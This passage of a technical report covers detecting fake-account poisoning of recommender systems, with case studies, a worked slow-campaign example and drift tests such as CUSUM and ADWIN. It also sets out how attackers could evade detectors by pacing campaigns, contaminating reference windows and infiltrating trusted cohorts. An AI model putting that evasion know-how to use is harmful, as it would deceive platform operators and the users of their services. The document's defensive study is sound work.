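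In the weeks after a seller began buying reviews, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. If all the extra reviews were bought, the attacker share of new reviews was about 50 per cent, but it may have been lower because higher sales also bring in genuine reviews. This kind of campaign is much more abrupt than slow poisoning, and a weekly count of new reviews for each product could reveal it. Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews, but with an average delay of more than 100 days, after the sellers had already benefited.

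The average rating returned to its old level within two to four weeks. Sales rank and search position were still well above their earlier level after more than four weeks, but sales fell significantly once the sellers stopped soliciting reviews. One-star reviews also became more common. At least in this market, genuine customers did not sustain the promotion by themselves, and their complaints counteracted it.

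Most of these results only describe sales before and after the reviews, so advertising or price cuts could explain part of the rise. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions lost the benefit but were otherwise similar to the rest. Comparing the two groups showed that the manipulation itself improved sales rank.

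The higher search position means that Amazon ranked the products differently, which the Smith case does not show. It does not prove that a model had learned anything false, because a fixed formula that takes sales and reviews as inputs would also have moved these products up. Customers see the same list in both cases, but the operator has more to repair if a model is involved. Deleting the fake reviews corrects a formula's inputs at once, but it does not correct a model that has already learned from them.

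Operators also need to know roughly how common campaigns are. In a later study, the same researchers and a fourth colleague examined Amazon's whole home and kitchen category, which had 65,000 products and 6.1 million reviewers. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, they flagged about 1,500 products, or 2.3 per cent, as likely to have bought reviews because their reviewers were so closely connected. This figure is an estimate, since the researchers checked the flagged products with their own model. If it is about right, a detector that wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest products would produce nearly 1,300 false alarms in this category, almost as many as there are real campaigns.

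### Accounts on TikTok before Romania's 2024 election

Political campaigns have a fixed deadline. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days after the president declassified intelligence reports about the winner, Călin Georgescu. The intelligence services alleged that a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts had promoted Georgescu and had become very active only about two weeks before the vote. Some of the accounts were years old and had been almost dormant until then.

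These were allegations, and the reports did not measure what TikTok would have recommended without the accounts. Georgescu's videos reached a large audience, but genuine supporters also shared them, so the size of the audience does not show how much the network contributed. The public evidence is therefore stronger for coordinated activity than for a shift in the recommender's model.

The alleged timing is still useful for a threat model. If a campaign needs only two weeks before a vote, a detector that takes a month to flag it is no help, however accurate it is. If an attacker can use old accounts, an operator can't rely on account age as evidence that an account is genuine.

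### How few accounts are enough

These cases don't show how small an attack can be and still work, because nobody outside the platforms could vary the attack and watch the recommendations. Researchers can do this with public datasets. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have usually assumed an attacker needs fake accounts equal to at least 1 per cent of a platform's users, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. The paper presents an attack designed for 0.05 per cent, or 500 accounts on the same platform.

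The fake profiles in IndirectAD contain the target item and a trigger item, which is easier to recommend to the users the attacker wants to reach. The model learns to associate the two items and starts recommending the target to people who seem likely to want the trigger. Mao and colleagues measured exposure as the percentage of targeted users whose top 20 recommendations included the target. They tested the attack on four datasets and three types of recommender.

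Because the datasets are small, 0.05 per cent of users is very few accounts. The table also gives a rough attacker share, assuming each fake account interacts once with a target of average popularity.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | Average interactions per item | Rough attacker share | Rise in exposure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 5 | 8 | 38% | 0.10 to 0.48 |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 4 | 5 | 44% | 0.00 to 0.09 |
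| Steam games | 7 | 34 | 17% | 0.12 to 0.83 |
| MovieLens films | 1 | 233 | 0.4% | 0.21 to 0.42 |

The targets were more popular than most items in their datasets, so the real shares were probably lower than these. Even so, a minimum attack size given as a percentage of users is of little use without knowing how much genuine activity the target gets.

The rises in exposure are small, and some may be due to chance. On MovieLens, exposure without an attack differed by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points between two sets of runs, so a rise of 0.2 to 0.4 points from one fake account is weak evidence of an effect. For the books, every exposure figure in the main test is a multiple of 0.0952 per cent, which would fit a target group of about 1,050 people. In that case, five fake accounts got the book recommended to between one and five people in the group.

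Mao and colleagues also ran a test on randomly chosen readers and reported how much the results varied. With 0.05 per cent of users, IndirectAD reached an exposure of 0.19 per cent, while a simpler attack that promoted the book directly reached 0.15. The difference is smaller than IndirectAD's standard deviation of 0.05. With 0.1 per cent of users, the figures were 0.74 and 0.31, a much clearer advantage. There is therefore good evidence that attacks can work at levels well below 1 per cent, but weaker evidence for 0.05 per cent.

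Mao and colleagues ran an existing shilling detector on the fake profiles and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random genuine one. The highest AUC was 0.22, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the detector usually scored fake profiles as less suspicious than genuine ones. Reversing its scores would have given at least 0.78, but an operator would have no reason to do that in advance. A simple detector that looked for unusual pairs of items reached 0.72 with 0.1 per cent of users and 0.67 with 0.05 per cent.

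Mao and colleagues caution that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms. An attacker there would also have to pay for accounts, get past bot detection and fraud checks, and keep the timing of each account's activity plausible. The attack also requires access to part of the platform's own data or to data from a closely related source. In these tests, unlike in slow poisoning, all the fake profiles were present when training began.

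### A running example

The following campaign is the shared test case for the methods in later sections. A song on a streaming service gets an average of 1,000 genuine plays a day, with a standard deviation of 60, nearly twice what independent random plays would give. An attacker who wants the recommender to show the song to more listeners uses 600 accounts to add 3 plays on the first day, 6 on the second, 9 on the third and so on for 60 days.

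| Day | Fake plays that day | Fake plays in standard deviations | Attacker share that day | Fake plays so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 20 | 60 | 1 | 5.7% | 630 |
| 40 | 120 | 2 | 10.7% | 2,460 |
| 60 | 180 | 3 | 15.3% | 5,490 |

The 5,490 fake plays average about nine per account over two months, or roughly one a week. Any one of the accounts could belong to someone who likes the song. The 600 accounts would be 0.05 per cent of users on a service with 1.2 million, and a much smaller fraction on a major one. The operator can see which account played which song, when, and from what device and network, but does not know which accounts are fake.

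No documented case matches this example exactly. Smith's accounts were far busier and had no single target, and the Amazon sellers moved much faster. But there is some precedent for each of the example's features, which are a single target item, accounts with plausible histories, and a daily count low enough to avoid attention for weeks. The example is also simpler than reality, because genuine plays keep the same average throughout, unaffected by weekends or changes in taste, and the campaign attracts no new genuine listeners.

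The detector has more time to raise an alarm when the model has a longer memory. We again assume that the operator can tolerate a displacement of 0.05 radii. In the moving-average model, the campaign passes this limit on about day 18 with a window of 1,000 interactions, and on about day 26 with a window of 10,000.

An outlier test that raises an alarm above three standard deviations, or 1,180 plays, is too slow for this. If daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve, it has about a 12 per cent chance of raising an alarm by day 18 and an even chance by day 31. A lower threshold would speed it up but cause more false alarms, and a service that monitors a million such songs would already get about 1,350 of those a day at three standard deviations.

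Adding up the daily plays eventually gives a much stronger signal, since the 5,490 extra plays are nearly 12 times the standard deviation of a 60-day total. By day 18, however, the campaign has added only 513 plays, about twice the standard deviation of an 18-day total. Play counts alone are therefore fairly weak evidence when the shorter-memory model passes its limit, even if the operator knows the song's true average exactly.

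## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

A real operator does not know a song's true average and has to estimate it from past data, which may already include fake plays. An operator can also measure things other than plays, some of which respond sooner.

### Why overall accuracy is a poor signal

An attack on one item hardly affects a recommender's average accuracy. On a service with five million plays a day, the song in the running example accounts for 0.02 per cent of plays, so the average would barely change even if the model were wrong about every one of them. In Lam and Riedl's 24 experiments, the average prediction error never rose by more than 0.023 on a five-point scale. *Spattack* (2025) describes targeted attacks as typically stealthier than attacks on overall performance.

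Measured accuracy can even improve if the operator tests the model on incoming plays. Some of those plays come from the fake accounts, and a model trained on their earlier activity may predict their later activity well.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) raises a more general objection to using a model's error as a drift signal. The data can change without affecting the error, and the link between the two depends heavily on the type of model. The paper recommends examining the data directly.

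### Signals for a single item

An item's activity count is easy to collect and changes as soon as the fake accounts become active, but it doesn't show who was responsible or what the model has learned. On services that have ratings, the mean rating shows whether opinion has shifted, but it can look normal while a campaign is working. On Amazon, the products' average ratings fell back within weeks, while their search positions were still well above their old level.

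Both signals can miss an attack on one part of the audience. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, studied fake accounts that imitate a group of users with similar tastes. Items with few ratings from that group were particularly vulnerable, and the size of the group mattered much less. Suppose the fake accounts in the running example imitate a group of listeners who together play the song 100 times a day. On day 60, fake plays make up 15 per cent of all the song's plays but 64 per cent of that group's. The operator should therefore count plays by group as well as in total.

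How often the system recommends an item is closer to what the attacker wants to change than the item's predicted rating is. It can also change a lot when predicted ratings barely change, because it depends only on the order near the top of the list. In Lam and Riedl's experiments with the item-based algorithm, 100 bots with random filler ratings raised the target films' predicted ratings by only 0.07 points on average, but the number of target films in a typical user's top 40 rose by 229 per cent, from 0.24 to about 0.8.

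A rise in recommendations does not show what an attacker intended. When the same kind of bots gave the target films the lowest possible rating, the films appeared in the top 40 more than four times as often as before. Recommendations can also rise without an attack, for example when an editor adds a song to a popular playlist. The rise also appears only after the model has changed. The item's average rank among all candidates, which Mao and colleagues also measured, can give somewhat earlier warning because it can improve before the item enters anyone's top 20.

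An attack may show up sooner in the mix of accounts playing a song than in its total plays. Suppose accounts less than 90 days old normally supply 5 per cent of the song's plays, or 50 a day, and all the attacker's accounts are new. On day 18 they add 54 plays. That raises total plays by less than one standard deviation but more than doubles plays from new accounts. If the ratio of variance to mean is the same for these plays as for all the song's plays, their standard deviation is about 13 a day, so the increase is about four standard deviations.

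The operator can make similar breakdowns by device and network. Many platforms limit how many accounts a person can register from one device or internet address, as Mao and colleagues note, so running hundreds of accounts takes either a lot of equipment or a way around the limits. An attacker with little equipment may produce an unusual concentration of plays on a few devices or networks. These breakdowns won't catch every attacker. Old accounts, like those in the Romanian allegations, would leave the mix of account ages unchanged, and Amazon's paid reviewers were real people who presumably used their own devices. Each additional breakdown is also another test that can raise a false alarm.

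### Shifts in an item's vector

An item's learned vector combines information about what people did with information about who they are. Shams and Leith examined what happens to it when fake ratings arrive. If the system holds the item vectors fixed and updates only the users, the fake ratings leave every genuine user's vector unchanged. If it holds the user vectors fixed and updates the items, the target's vector can move substantially. The new vector for item i is

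qᵢ = (Σ pᵤpᵤᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ pᵤrᵤᵢ

Both sums run over the users who rated the item, and I is the identity matrix. The formula gives the item vector that best fits those users' ratings, with λ again shrinking it slightly towards zero.

Changes in a film's vector can be more informative than changes in its mean rating. For example, suppose users fall into two groups, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ninety users in the first group give a film 4 stars, and ten in the second give it 2. If we ignore λ, the film's vector is (4, 2). Ten fake accounts now join the second group and give the film 5 stars. The film's mean rating rises only from 3.80 to 3.91, but its vector moves to (4, 3.5), which raises the second group's predicted rating from 2 to 3.5.

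*Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) uses this to detect false ratings. The method looks for shifts in item vectors that reflect both unusual ratings and the characteristics of the users who gave them. It is unsupervised, so it needs no labelled examples of fake and genuine profiles.

An operator could apply the same idea as follows:

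1. Freeze the user vectors and compute each item's vector from ratings in a reference period.
2. Add a batch of newer ratings and compute the item vectors again.
3. Measure how far each item has moved, and in which direction.
4. Compare each shift with those of items that had a similar number of old and new ratings, since items with little data move more by chance.

The attacks in these experiments promoted a specific item with false ratings, and some attackers disguised their profiles. Shams and Leith report that detection was effective in various scenarios. Their study of targeted attacks used two real datasets. Fake users gave the target item the highest rating and gave filler items ratings typical of the group they were imitating. This simple method was enough to promote an item within the group.

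Whether the operator detects slow poisoning depends on which earlier vector they use for comparison. If the ten fake accounts in the example arrive one per update, the first moves the film's vector by 0.27 and the tenth by 0.08. A comparison with the previous update never shows a change of more than 0.27, while a comparison with the vector from before the campaign eventually shows the full 1.5. A service that records only plays also needs some evidence of what people chose not to play, because if every recorded value is 1, no rating is unusual.

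### Changes in nearest neighbours

A vector's individual numbers mean little after a full retraining, because the new model can represent the same relations between items in a rotated set of coordinates. One solution is to align the old and new vectors before comparing them. But in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021) found that aligning word vectors can conceal the changes it is supposed to help find, because the alignment tries to match every word to its earlier vector, including the words that have changed.

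They instead listed each word's nearest neighbours in the two sets and counted how many appeared in both lists. In tweets by younger celebrities, for example, the neighbours of "assist" included "points" and "scored", while in tweets by older ones they included "coordinate" and "locating". This method gave more stable results than alignment, and an analyst could see what had changed. Comparing neighbours should help detect attacks like IndirectAD, because the trigger item may appear among the target's new neighbours.

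An item's nearest neighbours also change without an attack. In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021), Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues trained matrix factorisation models ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. They compared each item's ten nearest neighbours using the Jaccard index, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. With one common algorithm, the average index ranged from 0.45 to 0.73 across five datasets, or about six to eight shared neighbours out of ten. Unpopular items had the least stable neighbours, and they are also the easiest to attack.

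An online recommender that continues training from its previous parameters should avoid most of this noise between updates. After a full retraining, the operator can measure the noise by training several models with different random starting values. *Analyzing Hypersensitive AI* (2018) measured instability in a company's product vectors by comparing the 15 nearest neighbours of 5,000 products, sampled from the 10,000 most frequent. An average over popular products is a reasonable check on the whole model, but it would be of little use for detecting an attack on one obscure item.

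### How a reference window absorbs an attack

Every signal must be compared with a reference. Hinder and colleagues describe several types of reference window. A fixed window keeps the same data until someone resets it, a sliding window keeps the same length and moves forward, and a growing window keeps its starting point and adds new data. A trained model can also serve as the reference in place of stored data, but a recommender that keeps learning from fake activity is a poor reference for detecting that activity.

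In the running example, the simplest sliding comparison is between the mean of the last seven days and the mean of the seven before. From day 14, both windows fall within the campaign, and because the fake plays grow by 3 a day, the later mean exceeds the earlier one by 21 plays. The daily standard deviation is 60 plays, so the difference between two seven-day means has a standard deviation of 60 × √(2/7), or about 32 plays, and the z-score is about 0.65. A song under no attack would score higher than that about a quarter of the time. The z-score is still about 0.65 on day 60, when the attacker supplies 15 per cent of the song's plays.

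The table shows the expected z-scores for other references. In the moving-average model, the song exceeds the tolerable displacement on about day 18 or day 26, depending on the model's memory.

| Comparison | Day 18 | Day 26 | Day 40 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 7 days with the previous 7 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Last 14 days with the previous 14 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Last 28 days with the previous 28 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
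| Last 7 days with 7 days from five weeks earlier | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Last 7 days with a growing window that began 28 days before the campaign | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Last 7 days with a fixed window of the 28 days before the campaign | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

The fixed window does best here because it contains no fake plays, but the example assumes that genuine interest never changes. If genuine plays instead fell steadily by 10 per cent over the 60 days as listeners tired of the song, the final z-score in the last row would be 3.0 instead of 6.7. If genuine plays rose by 10 per cent and nobody attacked, it would be 3.7. An outdated reference can therefore hide a real campaign or cause a song to be flagged for ordinary growth. The operator also doesn't know when the campaign began, so even an old window may contain fake plays.

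*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which tests drift detection for large online shops, compares neighbouring windows in one dataset and, in another, compares each new batch with a fixed set from before the drift. The fixed reference takes much less computing power. In that benchmark the clean period is known, whereas a recommender's operator has to find one.

### Using several window lengths

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* finds that small windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, while large windows may miss rapid ones. An operator can run several window sizes at once. By day 60, a steady ramp gives z-scores of about 0.65, 1.9 and 5.2 for windows of 7, 14 and 28 days, so scores that rise with window length are a sign of slow change. A brief burst would show up most clearly in the short windows. A rise and fall within the same window can cancel out in the average,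 though Hinder and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this is not a problem in practice.

An attacker can contaminate all of these windows by growing the campaign more slowly and for longer. If the z-scores are still increasing at the longest window, the operator should add a longer one.

Public health agencies have a similar problem when case counts from an outbreak enter the baseline they use to detect outbreaks. In a German example from *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014), a method called C1, which compares each count with the previous seven, raised alarms during a salmonella outbreak in 2011. Its threshold then rose so much that it would have missed a smaller outbreak straight afterwards.

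A related method, C2, leaves a two-day gap before the day it tests. *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* (2011) calls this a guard period, and *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for both methods. In the running example, the gap increases the expected excess from 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, while the alarm threshold is three. The gap may be long enough for a sudden outbreak, but it is far too short for a campaign that lasts two months.

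*Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* reports that when New York's health department lengthened C2's baseline from 7 days to 14 or 28, its average error in predicting daily counts changed little. Longer windows may still help against slow poisoning, because a short baseline that closely follows a campaign can predict each day's count very well and therefore fail to raise an alarm.

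### A fixed reference adjusted for season

An older reference is more likely to be clean, but it has to account for seasonal changes. The improved Farrington method, which Salmon and colleagues describe, fits a model to several years of counts, with a separate level for each part of the year. It leaves out the most recent 26 weeks so that an outbreak already under way does not raise its own baseline. That gap is about three times as long as the 60-day campaign in the running example.

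An attacker can still contaminate this reference with a campaign that is more than 26 weeks old. The Farrington method gives less weight to unusually high past counts, which helps with sharp outbreaks, but a slow campaign may contain no week high enough to be given less weight. With more than three years of data, the method can also include a long-term trend, and fake activity could become part of it. To look for contamination, the operator can leave out one past year at a time and recalculate the expected count. A large change suggests that the omitted year needs investigation, though a genuine surge in popularity would have the same effect.

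New items have no data from the previous year to compare with. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system that checks recommendations every four hours, withholds drift alerts until its oldest baseline record is at least three days old. This prevents false alarms just after a component is introduced, but an operator can't tell from three days of history whether a new song's early activity was genuine, and so needs something else to compare it with.

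### Comparison with similar items

Similar items can show what would probably have happened without an attack. If interest in a whole genre falls by 10 per cent, the operator can compare the song with others in that genre to remove most of that decline from the song's figures. The New York department made a simpler adjustment of this kind by correcting each syndrome's count for total emergency visits, and kept it in its final version of C2.

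The operator should choose the comparison group using information that the campaign cannot have affected, such as genre, release date and the number of plays before the period under test. The song's current nearest neighbours are a poor choice because the campaign may have made them neighbours.

The fake accounts' filler activity can contaminate the comparison group. If the target is compared with the average of 50 songs of the same size, the accounts would have to add 50 times as many plays to the group as to the target, or 274,500, to cancel out the campaign. This is feasible, since 600 accounts that each play 20 songs a day produce 720,000 plays in 60 days. If enough of those plays went to the comparison songs, the target would no longer stand out. But the group as a whole would rise relative to the rest of the catalogue, and the extra plays on different songs would come from the same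 accounts. Using the group's median instead of its average would force the attacker to raise about half the songs, and drawing the group at random from a larger set would make it harder to know which songs to raise.

### Building a trusted cohort

The operator can also compare groups of people. Lam and Riedl suggested giving new items some initial ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers. A trusted cohort extends this idea to a larger group of ordinary users, whose activity shows how interest is changing among accounts that are very likely to be genuine.

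The operator should admit accounts to the cohort based on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a year of payments from a card that no other account uses, together with a device that one person has used for a long time. Account age alone is not enough. The operator should also fix the membership before the test period and keep the exact admission rules secret. It should not exclude people for liking the target item, because measurements from the cohort would then understate genuine interest.

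Long-standing paying customers differ from other users, so their share of an item's activity will rarely equal their share of all accounts. The operator therefore has to compare their current share of activity with their past share, preferably within groups of users who have similar tastes. New trends may also reach these customers late, which would make a real trend look like a poisoning campaign at first.

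Suppose the cohort normally supplies 10 per cent of the song's plays, or 100 a day. In the last week of the campaign it still supplies 100 a day, but the song's daily average has risen to 1,171, so the cohort's share has fallen to 8.5 per cent. If plays inside and outside the cohort vary independently, and the operator knows the normal share exactly, this gives a z-score of about 2.5. With a cohort that normally supplies half the plays, the z-score would be about 7.5. A small cohort is easier to verify, but its plays are too noisy to reveal a small campaign quickly. Unlike a comparison with a fixed window, this one is unaffected when genuine interest rises or falls by the same proportion in both groups, so the cohort is also useful for judging an alarm.

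The attacker can contaminate the cohort by getting fake accounts into it. If 60 of the 600 accounts qualify, the cohort supplies 10 per cent of the fake plays as well as 10 per cent of the genuine ones, so its share does not change. To check for this, the operator can divide the cohort by when accounts were admitted and what evidence they were admitted on. A rise confined to accounts that qualified recently, or through one particular payment provider, suggests that the attacker has got accounts into the cohort. Paid reviewers like those on Amazon are harder to exclude, because they are genuine customers and may have every kind of evidence the operator asks for.

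## Setting a drift test that adds up small changes

A comparison of two windows uses only the data inside them, and each new comparison ignores the results of earlier ones. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, carries its evidence forward from day to day. Let xₜ be the number of standard deviations by which the value on day t exceeds its expected value. The test starts from S₀ = 0 and computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

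It raises an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h.

The test subtracts the allowance k from each day's value. When nothing has changed, xₜ averages zero, so the sum tends to fall. It climbs steadily only when xₜ averages more than k. The maximum keeps the sum from going below zero. Without it, a few quiet months would build up a large negative total that a campaign would have to cancel before the test could respond. The threshold h sets how high the sum must rise to trigger an alarm, so a higher h means fewer false alarms but later detection.

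*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the rule for choosing k. To detect a lasting shift of δ standard deviations, the operator should set k = δ/2. For values that follow a bell curve, δ/2 is the point above which a value is more likely to have come from the shifted process than from the unshifted one. With this k, CUSUM detects a shift of δ sooner on average than any other test with the same average run length, the mean time between false alarms. Setting k = 0.25 therefore aims the test at a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, which is 30 extra plays a day for the song in the running example.

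The advantage over single-day tests also shows up in real data. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applied a version of CUSUM to escalator maintenance records in which the times between faults and the repair times had become shorter. By the 16th observation, the sum was high enough to raise an alarm, even with the threshold set for an average of about 3,000 observations between false alarms. A separate test of each observation raised no alarm, even with that average set to 50.

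Rarely played songs need a different allowance k, because small counts do not follow a bell curve. For counts of independent random events, Bourazas gives the allowance for detecting a rise in the average from λ₀ to λ₁ as (λ₁ − λ₀)/(ln λ₁ − ln λ₀). To detect a rise from 4 plays a day to 6, the operator subtracts an allowance of 4.93 directly from each day's count. A second sum that adds up shortfalls can detect attempts to demote an item.

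### When the running example triggers an alarm

In the running example, the attacker adds 3 more fake plays each day than the day before and the standard deviation is 60, so the excess grows by 0.05 standard deviations a day. The table shows the sum without noise, for k = 0.25 and h = 8.

| Day | Excess that day (standard deviations) | CUSUM | Fake plays so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 45 |
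| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 165 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 360 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 630 |
| 22 | 1.10 | 7.65 | 759 |
| 23 | 1.15 | 8.55 | 828 |

The cumulative test raises an alarm on day 23, after 828 fake plays. A single-day rule with a threshold of three standard deviations doesn't raise one until day 60, after 5,490 fake plays. Each test would give a false alarm about once every 740 days, so the comparison is fair.

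The same reasoning gives the delay for any steady growth rate. Suppose the excess grows by β standard deviations a day. It takes k/β days to reach the allowance, and until then the sum stays at zero. After a further u days the daily excess is βu above the allowance, so the sum is about βu²/2. This reaches h when u = √(2h/β). The total delay is therefore approximately

k/β + √(2h/β)

For the running example, this is 5 + 17.9, or about 23 days.

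Noise could easily move the CUSUM alarm five days earlier or later. Random variation adds or subtracts about 4.2 standard deviations over the 18 days in which the sum is climbing, and the sum is rising by only 0.9 a day near the end. On average the alarm should come a few days earlier than the formula predicts, because the reset discards runs of low days but keeps runs of high ones. Noise speeds up the single-day rule more, giving it an even chance of an alarm by day 31, but CUSUM is still much faster.

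A recommender with a window of 10,000 interactions passes the tolerable displacement on about day 26, so day 23 is soon enough. Day 23 is too late for a recommender with a window of 1,000, which passes that displacement on about day 18.

A slower campaign takes longer to detect but adds fewer plays a day when the alarm comes:

| Growth in fake plays per day | Day of alarm | Fake plays that day | Fake plays so far |
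|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 90 | 720 |
| 3 | 23 | 69 | 828 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 52.5 | 945 |
| 0.6 | 65 | 39 | 1,287 |

The attacker needs more than 50 fake plays a day against 1,000 genuine ones to keep the displacement above 0.05 radii. The slowest campaign lasts more than two months but still triggers the alarm before it reaches that level. Going too slowly therefore fails for an attacker who wants recommendations, but an attacker who is paid for each play gains from the larger total of fake plays.

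The sum also gives an estimate of when the campaign began, which helps an operator decide which data to remove. Bourazas estimates the start as the day after the sum was last at zero. In the running example without noise, this is day 6, so an operator who deleted data only from then on would leave 45 fake plays in place. A slower campaign would stay below the allowance for longer, so the estimate would be even later.

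### What other drift tests accumulate

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) adds a fraction λ of today's value to 1 − λ times yesterday's average. It gives older days gradually less weight, whereas CUSUM weights every day since the last reset equally. With λ = 0.1 and a threshold of three times the average's standard deviation, an EWMA raises an alarm on day 22 of the running example. These settings do not give the same false-alarm rate as the CUSUM, so the one-day difference doesn't show which test is better. At 1,000 plays a day, an EWMA with λ = 0.1 discounts old data at about the same rate as a recommender with a window of 10,000 interactions.

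The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative of CUSUM that adds up the differences between the observed values and their running average, as *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025) explains. The operator doesn't have to supply an expected value, but a slow campaign raises the running average, which makes the differences smaller. With the same allowance and threshold, the alarm comes on day 26 of the campaign if the average starts with 28 clean days, and on day 36 if it starts with the campaign.

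ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent data and compares the averages before and after possible split points. If they differ significantly at some split, it discards the older part. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) calls ADWIN the gold standard among tests that track a model's errors, partly because it has guarantees on false positives.

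ADWIN's variable window suits slow change because a long stable period gives it a long reference. In the running example with 28 clean days beforehand, the best split has an expected z-score of about 2.4 on day 23, 3.8 on day 32 and 5.0 on day 40. The threshold has to allow for all the splits the test tries. When ADWIN raises an alarm, it discards the older data, which in this case is the clean data, so an operator investigating a possible attack should save a copy of the old window before ADWIN drops it.

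The drift detection method (DDM) tracks how often a model's predictions are wrong and compares the current error rate with the lowest so far, according to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026). DDM averages the error rate over all the data since the last reset, so a slow increase in errors barely changes the average at first. The early drift detection method (EDDM) was designed to respond sooner to gradual change. It measures the distance between consecutive errors, counted in predictions. If p is the average distance and σ is its standard deviation, EDDM divides p + 2σ by the highest value that sum has reached. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* gives the recommended thresholds for this ratio as 0.95 for a warning and 0.90 for drift.

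Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of its predictions wrong, at random. Its errors are then 10 predictions apart on average, and p + 2σ is about 29. If the error rate rises to 11 per cent, the ratio settles at about 0.91, which gives a warning, and at 11.2 per cent it falls below 0.90. EDDM is therefore sensitive to small changes, but its thresholds do not change with the number of errors averaged. After 30 errors, the average distance still has a standard error of about 17 per cent, so chance alone can produce a ratio below 0.90. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* finds EDDM better than DDM for moderately paced gradual change but more prone to false alarms from noise.

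| Test | What it accumulates | Effect of slow change | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Excess over an expected value, less an allowance | Builds up once the excess passes the allowance | No |
| EWMA | Recent values, with fading weights | Builds up, but older evidence fades | No |
| Page-Hinkley | Excess over the running average | Partly absorbed by the average | No |
| ADWIN | A window of variable length | Detectable if the window still contains old data | No |
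| DDM | Overall error rate | Diluted by earlier data | Yes |
| EDDM | Distances between errors | More sensitive than DDM, but noisy | Yes |

A label is the true outcome that a prediction is checked against. The first four tests need no labels when they run on play counts, but they would need them if an operator ran them on a model's errors. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes error monitoring as impractical when labels arrive late. A music service learns within minutes whether a listener skipped a song, so the delay is short for many predictions. Fake accounts are a greater difficulty because they supply labels too. The measured error can therefore fall during a campaign, and DDM and EDDM respond only when it rises.

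### Evidence from benchmarks

Researchers generally test these methods on classification errors, so the results are only a rough guide to monitoring plays. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors, all at their default settings, on 16 datasets. The detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most real changes but was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM gave few false alarms but were slow, while CUSUM was among the fastest.

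The results also depended heavily on the model whose errors the detectors monitored. On one artificial dataset with gradual changes, DDM averaged 238,456 observations between false alarms when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, but only 1,408 when it monitored a decision tree. It missed 70 per cent of the changes in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. A false-alarm rate measured on one recommender is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, or on the same one after a redesign.

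*What Changed?* (2026) tried to make the comparison fairer by adjusting each detector until it gave no false alarms on data without drift. None of the settings tested achieved this for DDM or EDDM. Page-Hinkley achieved it only with a threshold so high that it missed every change in a standard artificial dataset, and ADWIN missed 60 per cent of them. The paper used these results to argue for its own detector, and zero false alarms is a strict requirement. Even so, the results cast some doubt on ADWIN's reputation and suggest comparing detectors only after setting them to the same false-alarm rate.

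### False alarms across a catalogue

The usual way to estimate CUSUM's average run length is an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) chose for its simplicity. With H = h + 1.166, it is

(e^(2kH) − 2kH − 1) / (2k²)

The 1.166 corrects for the fact that the sum moves in daily steps and usually overshoots the threshold. For k = 0.25 and h = 8, H is 9.166 and the formula gives about 740 days.

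An operator that watches 100,000 songs with these settings will get about 136 false alarms a day, even though each song produces only one every two years on average. Reducing this to one a day requires an average run length of 100,000 days per song, which means raising h to about 17.7. In the running example, this delays detection from day 23 to day 32, after 1,584 fake plays. By then, the displacement has already exceeded the tolerable level for both memory lengths considered here.

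Common default settings are less suitable for such a catalogue. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which applies CUSUM to machine-learning data, reports that users often set k to half a standard deviation and h to four. These settings would also raise an alarm on day 23, but the average run length between false alarms is about 340 days per item, so the whole catalogue would produce almost 300 false alarms a day. Adding a second sum to detect falls would double that number.

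The best k depends on how fast the campaign grows. The table gives the approximate delay in days when h is set for one false alarm a day across 100,000 songs.

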